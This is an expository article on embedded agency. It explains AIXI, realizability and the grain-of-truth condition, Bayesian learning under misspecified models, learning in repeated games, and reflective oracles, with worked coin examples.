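# Ontological Crises and the Grain-of-Truth Requirement in Embedded Agency

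## Agents that are smaller than the world they model

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they act on. Such agents, including people, robots and programs running on servers, are made of the same material as their surroundings and are smaller than the world as a whole. Much of the standard theory of rational choice instead assumes that the agent is outside its environment, receiving observations from it and sending actions back. Demski and Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed the problems that arise without this assumption in *Embedded Agency* (2019), which set much of the field's vocabulary.

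Three of the difficulties arise because an agent smaller than its world has to leave things out of its model. The real world may match none of the descriptions the agent can consider. The agent may need several descriptions of the same world, at different levels of detail, which are hard to reconcile. And a goal stated in terms of one description may lose its meaning when a better description replaces it.

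### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant explain the contrast with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his mind. If he doesn't know which game he is playing, he can hold every possible game in his mind and rule out those that don't match what he sees on the screen. He never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game.

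Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change, with no screen and controller to mark the boundary between them. She is smaller than her environment, is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her, and can reason about herself and improve herself. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Emmy "embedded" and agents like Alexei "dualistic". They warn that Emmy's features are entangled. For instance, a world much larger than Emmy might contain copies of her, making it unclear which outputs are hers. Of these features, her size most directly affects what she can believe.

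### The vocabulary of belief, on a pair of coins

In a simple example, an agent watches someone throw two coins repeatedly and considers two possibilities. Either the coins are independent and match in half of all throws, or they are linked and match in three quarters of them. Each coin shows heads half the time in either case.

The agent's hypothesis space is the set of possible worlds it gives some probability, here the linked hypothesis and the independent one. The prior is the probability the agent gives each hypothesis before looking, say one half, and the posterior is the probability it gives each after looking. Suppose the first throw is a match. A match had probability 3/4 under the linked hypothesis and 1/2 under the independent one, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of the linked hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.60. If the coins followed some third pattern, the agent could not learn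 it from any number of throws. The assumption that the hypothesis space contains the real process is called realizability.

A utility function assigns each outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it, such as 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. An ontology is the set of states, objects and variables a model uses to describe the world. The coin-watcher's ontology has two variables, each with the values heads and tails, and does not include the metal of the coins or the air they fall through. A latent variable is one that the agent never observes but posits to explain what it does observe, such as a magnet under the table that pulls both coins toward the same randomly chosen face on each throw. An abstraction is a map from detailed descriptions to coarser ones that keeps some distinctions and drops the rest, as when an agent writes down "match" or "mismatch" and forgets the faces.

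### AIXI, an agent larger than its environment

Alexei has an exact mathematical counterpart in AIXI, a model of an ideal learning agent. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines its choice of actions in a single line, which is easier to read in two pieces. The first piece gives a weight to each series of percepts $x$ that the agent might receive if it takes the series of actions $a$, where a percept is an observation together with a reward:

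$$w(x \mid a) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a)=x} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

$U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and each program $q$ is one complete hypothesis about the environment. The sum collects the programs that turn those actions into exactly those percepts, and it weights a program of $\ell(q)$ bits by $2^{-\ell(q)}$. A program ten bits shorter than another therefore gets 1,024 times the weight. This weighting is the Solomonoff prior. Demski and Garrabrant describe it as the output of a universal machine that takes coin flips as its input, since $\ell$ flips spell out any particular program of that length with probability $2^{-\ell}$. The second piece is planning. At step $k$ the agent takes the action

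$$\arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} R \, w(x \mid a)$$

where $R$ is the total reward from step $k$ to the last step $m$ of its life. AIXI averages over what it might perceive and maximises over what it might do, in alternation. It learns by elimination: a program that conflicts with the history so far drops out of the sum.

AIXI thus considers every computable world at once, but no computer can run it. Hutter calls it only limit-computable, meaning that a program could produce better and better guesses at its next action but could never confirm that a guess was final. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the agent a Cartesian dualist and also compare it to a person playing a video game. They point out that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its hypothesis space. AIXI therefore does not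 consider any world that contains a second AIXI, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains.

Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI defines good reasoning only for an agent far bigger than the environment it learns about. They do not object that AIXI is impossible to run. A theory can be useless as software and still explain something. They think that Emmy, their example of an embedded agent, faces problems different in kind from doing the same task with less computation.

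### Why Emmy cannot hold one complete hypothesis

Emmy cannot use Alexei's method, which requires a stock of complete world models to rule out, because she cannot store even one. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, an agent "can't fit inside its own head". A fully detailed model of her environment would have to include Emmy herself and every detail of her memory, including the part that holds the model. Her model of herself alone would fill her memory, leaving no room for the rest of the environment.

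A counting argument leads to the same conclusion. A memory of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible states. A world consisting of that memory and one more bit has $2^{n+1}$, so the memory cannot have a separate state for each state of the world.

The laws of physics and a starting state would describe the world completely, and they might fit on a few pages. Demski and Garrabrant grant that an agent smaller than the world could know them, but it could work out what follows from them only very roughly. This is a serious problem for a Bayesian, who updates a hypothesis according to the probability it gives to each observation. The update on the coins, for example, required the figures 3/4 and 1/2. Emmy therefore cannot hold a complete hypothesis in a form that she can use, because she cannot compute the predictions she needs to update its probability.

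*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalises the limit in an environment that follows the same local rule everywhere and can carry out any computation. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid in which each cell turns black or white according to its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent in such a world is a finite automaton, simulated by the grid itself, that takes inputs from its boundary, updates its internal state and produces outputs. The paper proves that the size of the internal state bounds the agent's capacity, so there are always sequences of inputs and outputs it cannot realise. Enlarging the agent raises this bound but does not remove it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards in a given environment, a designer can in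 principle enlarge the agent until it outgrows the environment. This contrast depends heavily on the assumption that the grid is infinite, whereas the counting argument requires only one bit outside the agent.

### Measuring what a model leaves out

Information theory measures what an agent knows, and what it has dropped, in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. In the example of the linked coins, $X$ is the first coin and $Y$ is the second. Heads-heads and tails-tails each have probability 3/8, and the two mixed results each have probability 1/8. The definitions below are from Witten's *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (2018), with logarithms to base 2.

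The entropy of a variable is $H(X) = -\sum p \log p$, where the sum is over its possible values. *What Is a Macrostate?* describes it as the smallest number of binary distinctions needed, on average, to specify the value. Each coin alone has an entropy of 1 bit. The pair has 1.811 bits rather than 2 because the link makes the second coin partly predictable from the first.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains in one variable after the agent learns another, $H(Y|X) = H(X,Y) - H(X)$. For the coins it is 0.811 bits. Mutual information is the amount by which the uncertainty fell, $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$, or 0.189 bits. It is symmetric, so the agent learns the same amount about either coin from the other.

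The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares a true distribution $P$ with a model $Q$:

$$D(P\|Q) = \sum p \log \frac{p}{q}$$

Let $Q$ be the hypothesis that the coins are independent, with probability 1/4 for each of the four results. The divergence is 0.189 bits per throw, which equals the mutual information between the coins. Witten shows that the two quantities are always equal when the model gives each variable its correct distribution but treats the variables as independent. The loss accumulates, so after a hundred throws with typical frequencies, the evidence favours the linked hypothesis by a factor of about 480,000.

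Divergence is not symmetric. If the coins were independent and the agent believed they were linked, the divergence would be 0.208. The divergence is infinite when the model gives probability zero to something that can happen, for example if the coins always match in the model but can differ in the world.

An agent with room to store only one symbol per throw could record either the face of the first coin or whether the coins matched. The face carries 0.189 bits about the second coin but none about whether the coins matched, since a match is as likely after heads as after tails. Recording whether they matched gives no information about either face alone. Which abstraction is better depends on what the record is for.

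### Four uses for the information that stays

An agent that must leave something out may need to keep different information depending on whether it wants to predict, choose actions, state a goal, or translate what it knows into another model.

An agent that only needs to predict its observations can ignore whatever doesn't affect them. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of a car with a speed, an acceleration and a colour. An agent predicting whether the car will stop can ignore the colour. An embedded agent has more to predict than someone watching the car, because its own actions are also events in the world. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) defines a minimal model of the joint stream of actions and observations, in which histories share a state if they lead to the same predictions about both.

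Choosing an action can require less information. If a gambler may bet even money on the second coin after seeing the first, she needs only the rule "bet on the same face", whether the coins match in 75 or 95 per cent of throws. Researchers in reinforcement learning have ranked abstractions by how much information they keep. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares types ranging from a strict one, which merges two situations only if they have the same rewards and each action leads to the same place, to a very loose one, which merges any two situations with the same best action. All of them preserve the optimal policy except the loosest, which sometimes fails. *Decision-Centered Abstractions via Orthogonal Estimation of Difference-of-Q Functions* (2024) attributes the problem to learning. An optimal policy can still be written in terms of the merged situations, but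 they hold too little information for an agent to find it. The agent needs some record of how much worse the wrong actions are.

As an agent takes on more goals, choosing well depends more on predicting accurately. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to handle a wide enough range of simple goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, which an observer could recover from the agent's policy. This is plausible because, if the gambler is offered bets at many different odds, the ones she accepts will reveal the 75 per cent. The original proof assumes a finite environment that the agent observes in full. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to hidden states and to agents that randomise, though the model is less accurate for randomising agents. To be very general, Emmy would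 need an accurate model of her environment, but she has no room for a complete one.

An agent's model must include whatever its goal refers to, even when that detail is irrelevant to other predictions. The colour of a car doesn't affect whether it stops, but an agent tasked with keeping the car red must represent it. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, treats a goal as a utility function on the states of the agent's ontology, so the goal is only as well defined as those states. A more detailed model does not necessarily help. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that everything people value exists only in high-level models, such as those that contain tables and chairs. If so, an agent could predict every particle in a room and still not know how those particles correspond to the thing it was supposed to protect.

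An agent needs to translate between models when it replaces its own model or compares it with another agent's. Suppose a second watcher records the first coin's face and whether the coins matched. This record can be converted into a record of the two faces and back without loss, because each determines the other. If a watcher records only that the coins matched, the best translation into faces is a probability distribution, with heads-heads and tails-tails equally likely. How much an abstraction has to keep for translation depends on the other model, and an agent usually has to decide what to forget before it has seen that model.

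## The grain-of-truth requirement and what fails without it

Most theorems about Bayesian learning assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is a complete description of the real world. An agent whose models all leave something out does not meet this assumption, and statisticians rarely meet it either. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) says that people rarely know that one of their hypotheses represents the real process exactly. But a statistician who sees a poor fit can write down a better model, and in a small enough problem that model may be right. An embedded agent can also improve its hypotheses, but it will never have room for the true one in a form it can use.

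### Realizability, grain of truth and absolute continuity

Let $P$ be the process that generates the observations. The agent has a list of hypotheses and gives each hypothesis $h$ a prior probability $\pi(h)$. Realizability means that $P$ is on the list and $\pi(P)$ is greater than zero. The agent's overall forecast is a mixture of the hypotheses,

$$M(x) = \sum_h \pi(h)\,h(x)$$

where $h(x)$ is the probability that $h$ gives to a series of observations $x$.

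The grain-of-truth condition applies to the agent's overall belief $Q$, however the agent arrived at it. The belief has a grain of truth if, for some positive $\lambda$,

$$Q = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)R$$

where $R$ can be any other distribution. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, writes the same condition as $Q(x) \ge \lambda P(x)$ for every finite series $x$. Any agent that satisfies realizability has a grain of truth, with $\lambda = \pi(P)$. The name comes from game theory, where $P$ includes the strategies of the other players. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the condition is much harder to meet there. In ordinary machine learning the assumption may be unrealistic, but it is usually at least consistent, whereas in a game it can contradict itself.

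Absolute continuity is a weaker condition than a grain of truth. $P$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$ if every event with probability zero under $Q$ also has probability zero under $P$, so that nothing the agent has ruled out can happen. Leike gives an example that meets this condition without a grain of truth. The agent believes that a coin is fair, but the coin lands heads with probability $2/3$ until the first tails and is fair after that. The agent's probability for $t$ heads in a row is $(3/4)^t$ times the true one, or about 0.3 per cent of it after 20 heads. This ratio eventually falls below any fixed $\lambda > 0$, so there is no grain of truth. Absolute continuity still holds because tails will eventually come up, and the agent's beliefs about later flips are correct.

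Absolute continuity covers events in the infinite future, so an agent can violate it without ever seeing anything it thought impossible. For example, an agent might be certain that a coin has a one-third chance of landing heads when the true chance is two thirds. Any finite series of flips is possible under either probability. But the agent assigns probability zero to heads making up more than half of all flips in the long run, when the true probability of that is one.

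### Merging

Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that if $P$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$, then with probability one the agent's forecast of the entire future approaches the true forecast as observations accumulate. They measured the distance between forecasts by total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two forecasts give to any single event.

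This includes events that no finite set of observations could confirm. In Leike's example, an agent sees one object after another in a world where all ravens are black. If the agent's belief meets the condition, its probability that every raven it will ever see is black tends to one, even though at any point it has seen only finitely many.

The proof tracks the ratio of the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the data so far. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* shows that under absolute continuity this ratio converges to a positive, finite number. Once it has settled, further observations no longer favour either forecast, which can only happen if the two agree. Leike also cites a partial converse: if the two forecasts merge in this sense, and neither rules out a finite series that the other allows, then absolute continuity holds. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity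 in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe the condition as agreement on which events are possible, and note that Kalai and Lehrer applied the theorem to players in repeated games.

Merging can be slow. QuantEcon simulates two agents watching a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time. Both spread their belief over every possible bias, but one begins by giving heads a probability of 11 per cent and the other 89 per cent. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip differ by about one percentage point, but the total variation distance between their forecasts of the whole future is still 0.23, down from 0.99.

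The theorem does not apply to this coin. An agent that spreads its belief smoothly over all biases gives probability zero to a bias of exactly 0.65. It therefore also gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 65 per cent, which is certain to occur, and neither agent will ever correct this error. Both still learn to predict the next flip, because each gives some probability to every interval around the true bias. An agent therefore doesn't need a grain of truth to predict the next observation if it has hypotheses arbitrarily close to the truth. The serious problems begin when even the closest hypothesis is some distance from the truth.

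### The guarantee that survives

Log loss measures how badly an agent predicts. When something happens to which the agent gave probability $p$, it loses $-\log_2 p$ bits, so it loses one bit on an event it thought had an even chance. The mixture $M$ is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

$$M(x) \ge \pi(h)\,h(x)$$

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides turns this into a statement about losses:

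$$-\log M(x) \le -\log h(x) - \log \pi(h)$$

The agent's total loss therefore exceeds that of any hypothesis $h$ by at most $-\log \pi(h)$. If the agent gave $h$ a prior probability of 1/1,024, the excess is at most 10 bits, however long the series. The derivation doesn't use $P$, so the bound holds for any data.

Demski and Garrabrant explain the result by treating each hypothesis as an expert and its probability as the agent's trust in that expert. Whenever an expert predicts better than the agent, the agent's trust in it rises, and the agent would copy the expert exactly before its loss exceeded the bound. Under the Solomonoff prior, the experts include every computable predictor. Demski and Garrabrant therefore think it misleading to say that AIXI assumes a computable world, since its loss relative to any computable predictor is bounded whatever the world is like.

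If the truth is one of the hypotheses, the same inequality limits the agent's loss relative to the truth. Leike shows that the total Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true process and the belief is then at most $-\log \lambda$ over the whole future. Since the total is finite, the errors must eventually fade. Without realizability, the agent is only sure of doing about as well as its best hypothesis, which may predict very badly. In an extreme case from Leike, each new symbol is whichever one the agent considered less likely, so the agent loses at least one bit on every symbol. By the inequality, each of its hypotheses must also lose at least about one bit per symbol, while someone who knew the rule would lose nothing.

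### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose an agent has only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 40 per cent of the time or that it does so 60 per cent of the time, and thinks them equally likely. The coin is fair, so both hypotheses are false. Statisticians call such a hypothesis space misspecified.

Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60 per cent hypothesis by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The posterior odds are therefore

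$$1.5^{\,\text{heads} - \text{tails}}$$

An excess of ten heads brings the odds to about 58 to 1, making the agent 98 per cent confident in a false hypothesis, and an excess of ten tails makes it equally confident in the other one. With a fair coin, the number of heads minus tails is a random walk that returns to zero infinitely often and eventually passes any limit in both directions. The agent therefore becomes almost certain of one hypothesis, then of the other, and keeps switching forever. These swings do not get smaller with time. After 10,000 flips the typical excess is around 100, and there is a 93 per cent chance that the agent is at least 98 per cent sure of something false.

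The bounded-loss guarantee still holds. Each hypothesis began with probability one half, so the agent's loss never exceeds that of the better hypothesis by more than one bit. But the divergence between a fair coin and either hypothesis is about 0.029 bits per flip, so in the long run the agent's loss relative to the truth grows at that rate, reaching roughly 270 bits on average after 10,000 flips.

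Updating makes this agent worse at prediction. Before the first flip, its forecast for heads is 0.5, the average of 0.4 and 0.6, which is correct. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) reports a similar effect for a fair coin with hypotheses of 0.3 and 0.6. On average, the forecast is close to the truth after a few flips, then moves away toward 0.6 as the data accumulate.

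### Where a misspecified posterior settles

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up within a set of hypotheses he named the asymptotic carrier. This set contains only the truth when the model is correct, but it may contain several hypotheses when the model is incorrect, and the posterior then need not converge to any fixed division of probability between them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed, also under certain conditions, that the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. For the fair coin, the hypotheses 0.4 and 0.6 are tied at 0.029 bits, so the agent swings between them. If 0.3 replaces 0.4, the agent settles on 0.6, because 0.3 has a larger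 divergence of 0.126 bits.

A similar problem can arise even when the agent's predictions become accurate. *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* (Autzen, 2018) discusses an agent that believes a coin is biased toward either heads or tails, with every size of bias equally likely, when the coin is actually fair. The agent's estimate of the bias approaches one half, so it predicts well, but its probability that the coin favours heads does not approach one half. If many such agents each watch their own fair coin, their probabilities approach an even spread between zero and one as the number of flips grows. In the limit, one agent in ten will be more than 90 per cent sure that its coin favours heads, and another one in ten that it favours tails. Autzen argues that an agent in this position should become less likely to hold a strong opinion as the data grow.

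A person who saw a coin land heads in half of 10,000 flips could notice that the hypothesis of 60 per cent heads fits badly, even if the only alternative fits slightly worse. Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with each other, so an agent needs some further check to notice that all of them are bad.

### Calibration, means, latent variables and causes

Demski and Garrabrant list five things that can go wrong without realizability. The posterior can oscillate forever, as it does for the agent with two hypotheses about the coin. That agent is also badly calibrated. An agent is calibrated if events it gives a 60 per cent probability happen 60 per cent of the time. This agent gives heads a probability close to 60 or 40 per cent on almost every flip, but the coin lands heads half the time in both cases.

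Estimates of averages can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose a lottery ticket pays a million dollars with probability one in a thousand, so it is worth \$1,000 on average. The agent considers only two chances of winning, one in ten and one in a million. The lower figure diverges less from the truth, by under 0.01 bits per ticket compared with 0.14, so the agent settles on it and values the ticket at \$1. If the prize were a hundred times larger, the error in dollars would be too, but the predictive loss would be the same because log loss depends on the probabilities of outcomes and not on how much they matter.

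Estimates of latent variables can be wrong even when there is no predictive loss. Suppose an agent watches a water-tank gauge that reads two litres too high, and all of its hypotheses treat the gauge as accurate. The agent may predict every reading perfectly and still always overestimate the water by two litres. A grain of truth about the readings would not help, since the agent already has their distribution right. To correct its estimate, it would need a hypothesis in which the gauge is faulty, and an observation that could distinguish a faulty gauge from an accurate one.

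The agent may also get causes wrong. Suppose a magnet under a table makes two coins match in three quarters of throws, as in the earlier example of a latent variable. An agent whose hypotheses include no hidden causes can explain the matches by supposing that the first coin influences the second. It will predict the throws correctly, but it will wrongly expect that placing the first coin heads up by hand makes the second more likely to land heads.

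How much these failures matter depends on the agent's goal. AIXI's reward is part of what it perceives, so a mistake about something it never observes harms it only if the mistake makes it mispredict its rewards. By contrast, an agent tasked with maintaining 50 litres of water in the tank will keep the gauge at 50 while the tank holds 48, and no reading will reveal the error. If Demski and Garrabrant are right that the things people value exist only in high-level models, then most goals worth giving an agent refer to latent variables in this way, and the agent would depend most on the estimates that the bounded-loss guarantee does not protect.

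### Whether bounded predictive loss is enough

An agent has only its observations to go on, but a guarantee about predicting them can be enough for one task and not for another. In an example from Leike, a binary symbol is 1 with probability 1/3, and the agent believes the probability is 1/4. If the agent only has to name the more likely symbol, it names 0 every time, just as it would if it knew the true probability. But if someone offers it a bet that returns \$3.50 for every dollar staked on a 1, its error leads it to refuse, even though the bet is worth taking at the true probability.

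Good log loss can also accompany bad predictions by other measures. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, generated data in which half the observations were scattered randomly around a flat line and the other half all fell at a single point on it. Their hypotheses were curves of varying complexity, all of which wrongly assumed that the amount of noise was the same everywhere. The flat line was one of these hypotheses and had substantial prior probability. It was the closest to the truth in divergence and the best at predicting values. Yet as the data grew, the posterior moved to more and more complex curves, which made large squared errors.

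Grünwald and van Ommen trace these errors to the mixture's unusually good log loss. A mixture of bad curves can give a better probability distribution than any single curve, and Bayes' rule favors such mixtures even though the average of their curves is a poor estimate. They propose making the agent learn more slowly by raising the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power below one, about 0.4 in one of their experiments. They accept that ordinary Bayesian updating is fine for anyone who cares only about log loss. The experiments used artificial data, and they say further study is needed to find out whether similar effects occur in real data.

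The reply is weakest when the agent has to act. The guarantee covers only the observations that the agent's own actions lead to. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that opening a door would be disastrous, and so never opens it. It may predict everything it sees without loss, even if what it wants is behind the door.

Demski and Garrabrant note that the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability. One result is that AIXI obtains the highest expected reward if the environment is a random draw from the Solomonoff prior, which they consider close to a restatement of AIXI's definition. Another applies to a modified agent that uses Thompson sampling, repeatedly picking a hypothesis at random according to its posterior probability and acting for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Leike proved that the value of this agent's behaviour approaches the best possible in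 any environment in its hypothesis space. Leike also found that an unlucky choice of prior can make AIXI itself misbehave drastically, so realizability alone is not enough for AIXI to act well. Demski and Garrabrant wrote in 2019 that they did not know whether AIXI would act well without realizability. Infra-Bayesianism, a later theory in which hypotheses may describe only part of the world, is an attempt to prove guarantees about actions without this assumption.

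A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, the forum version of Demski and Garrabrant's discussion, raised a different objection. The Solomonoff mixture does well because it can consult every computable predictor, but any agent someone could build is just one of those predictors. On this view, a good practical agent no more approximates the ideal than a strong chess player approximates a vote among all possible chess players. Another commenter answered that ideal methods can still guide practical ones. Searching every possible chess game is infeasible, but searching a few moves ahead and then estimating who is winning works well. The bounded-loss inequality holds either way, because it also applies to small mixtures. Emmy could run a handful of simple predictors, weight them by Bayes' rule, and predict almost as well as the best of them, however far that one was from the truth.

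## Agents that must predict one another

An embedded agent often shares its world with other agents that are trying to predict it. If only one agent is learning, the truth does not depend on which hypotheses that agent considers, so a larger hypothesis space could in principle include the truth. But when several agents predict each other, each agent's behaviour depends on its hypotheses about the others. Adding a hypothesis to one agent's space can change how that agent behaves, and therefore which hypotheses the others need.

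### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players choose heads or tails at the same time. The matcher wins if the choices are the same, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Suppose each player makes a definite prediction of the other's choice and plays the best response to it. If the matcher predicts heads, he plays heads. If the mismatcher predicts this correctly, she plays tails, so his prediction is wrong. The same happens if he predicts tails, so the two players' predictions cannot both be correct.

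Predicting with probabilities makes the two players' predictions consistent only if both give each face a probability of exactly one half and both randomise evenly. A matcher who gives heads a probability of 0.51 always plays heads, just as he would if he were certain of it. Even randomising by both players is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. But a player who expects heads and tails equally often has no reason to randomise, because either choice is equally good for him. The matcher could just as well always play heads, and a mismatcher who learns from experience would then learn to beat him every time.

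The players could instead try to predict each other's choices by simulation. If both are programs and each has the other's code, the matcher runs the mismatcher's program, which runs the matcher's program, and so on without end, so a faster computer would not help. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to guess which of two cups Westley has poisoned by speculating about what Westley thinks Vizzini will think.

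### Why adding the missing strategy fails

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why two players who each add the other's actual strategy to their hypotheses can end up adding strategies forever. A new hypothesis changes a player's forecast, which may change its best strategy. That strategy may be missing from the other player's hypotheses, and adding it there can change the other player's best strategy in turn. The players need a set of strategies that already contains the best strategies of any player whose hypotheses come from that set. The set of all strategies meets this condition, but it is uncountable, and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many strategies.

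*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example of a small set of strategies that works, using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In any single round of this game, each player does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Every strategy in the set cooperates until some chosen step, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. One of the strategies never defects first. A Bayesian player with any prior over this set cooperates until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defects forever. That behaviour is also in the set, so two such players have a grain of truth about each other.

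Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, breaks this property. The best response may now be to offer cooperation again after a defection, which no strategy in the set does unprompted. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers. AIXI has the same problem, because none of its hypotheses contains a second AIXI.

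### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

In 1993 Kalai and Lehrer proved that players with a grain of truth will learn to play an approximate equilibrium. As Wyeth and colleagues present the theorem, the players repeat the same game forever and see each other's actions after every round. Each player knows its own payoffs, holds independent beliefs about each opponent's strategy, and maximises its expected discounted reward under those beliefs. The true course of play must also be absolutely continuous with respect to each player's beliefs, which a grain of truth guarantees. The players don't have to know each other's payoffs or believe that their opponents are rational.

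By the theorem, for any positive $\varepsilon$, the players will with probability one behave, from some time on, almost as they would in an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching strategy, even knowing everyone else's. The players' forecasts approach the truth by Blackwell and Dubins's merging theorem, and a best response to a nearly correct forecast is nearly a best response to what the opponents will actually do.

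The result is surprising for matching pennies. Players who care mostly about the next round must end up randomising almost evenly, yet a Bayesian always has a deterministic best strategy. Wyeth and colleagues point out that both can be true if the players' hypotheses leave out those deterministic best strategies.

### Two impossibility results

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem does not show that a rich set of hypotheses can satisfy its conditions. Nachbar (1997) attacked the grain-of-truth premise. Wyeth and colleagues summarise his result, which covers games like matching pennies, as a list of four properties that no set of strategies can have together:

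- Each player learns to predict the others.
- The set is closed under simple changes, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every randomising strategy, the set has a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the set.

The conflict arises in matching pennies. Suppose the matcher's learning leads him to a deterministic strategy in the set. Swapping heads and tails in that strategy produces one that always plays the opposite face to his, and the set must contain this strategy too. If the mismatcher uses it, he should eventually learn to predict her and start winning, but her strategy beats his in every round.

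Foster and Young (2001) challenged the premise that perfectly rational players can learn to predict each other. In their argument, again as Wyeth and colleagues report it, they add a small random amount drawn from a continuous distribution to each payoff. The probability that heads and tails have exactly equal value is then zero, so a rational player never randomises. If the players could predict each other, the losing player would exploit the other's predictable choices. So they must either fail to predict each other or fail to act rationally on their beliefs.

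### Reflective oracles

In the theory of computation, an oracle is a hypothetical device that a program can consult for answers it may be unable to compute. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015, which answer questions about programs that may consult the same oracle.

A query consists of a program $T$, an input $x$ and a fraction $p$ between 0 and 1. The program may flip coins as well as consult the oracle. The query asks whether $T$, given $x$, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. In the version that Leike and colleagues use, two rules force the answer:

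$$P_T(1 \mid x) > p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the answer is } 1$$

$$P_T(0 \mid x) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the answer is } 0$$

If neither rule applies, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random, with a probability that is fixed for that query. This happens when $p$ equals the probability of a 1, and can also happen when the program might run forever without any output. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 for any $p$ below 0.5 and 0 for any $p$ above 0.7, but it may give either answer when $p$ is between 0.5 and 0.7, inclusive.

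Wyeth and colleagues use a stricter definition. For each program and input, the oracle may randomise only at a single value of $p$, called $q$, which must lie in the free range. If $q$ is 0.6 in this example, the oracle in effect splits the missing probability evenly between 1 and 0. A program can then find $q$ to any desired precision by repeatedly halving the range of $p$.

Randomising lets the oracle avoid the contradictions that self-reference usually causes. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers with a fair coin flip, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to give either answer.

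No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues proved that at least one is limit-computable. Their algorithm assigns each of the first $k$ queries a provisional answer probability that is a multiple of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs in those queries for $k$ steps to check for violations of the oracle's rules, then extends the table to more queries at higher precision. If no extension passes the check, it backtracks, but this happens only finitely often at each level, so every entry converges.

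### Matching pennies with an oracle

Suppose both players can consult the same reflective oracle. The matcher asks it whether the mismatcher's program plays heads with probability greater than one half, and plays heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. The mismatcher asks the same question about the matcher's program, but plays tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no.

Let $m$ be the probability that he plays heads and $n$ the probability that she does. If $n$ were above one half, the oracle would answer 1 to his query, so he would always play heads. It would then also answer 1 to her query, so she would always play tails, and $n$ would be zero. If $n$ were below one half, he would always play tails, so she would always play heads, and $n$ would be one. Both cases are contradictory, so $n$ is exactly one half. $m$ must also be one half, because any other value would make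 her choice certain. So the oracle must answer both queries with a fair coin flip.

Each program makes one query and halts without simulating the other, so there is no infinite regress. All the randomness comes from the oracle's answers, not from the programs. The oracle is consistent only if its tie-breaking produces the equilibrium.

### A hypothesis space that contains its own best agents

Leike and colleagues extend this idea to agents that learn. They treat every program that can flip coins and consult a fixed reflective oracle as a possible environment. If a program might not halt, the oracle fills in the missing probability. This set of environments includes every computable one, and because it is countable, a prior can give each member positive probability.

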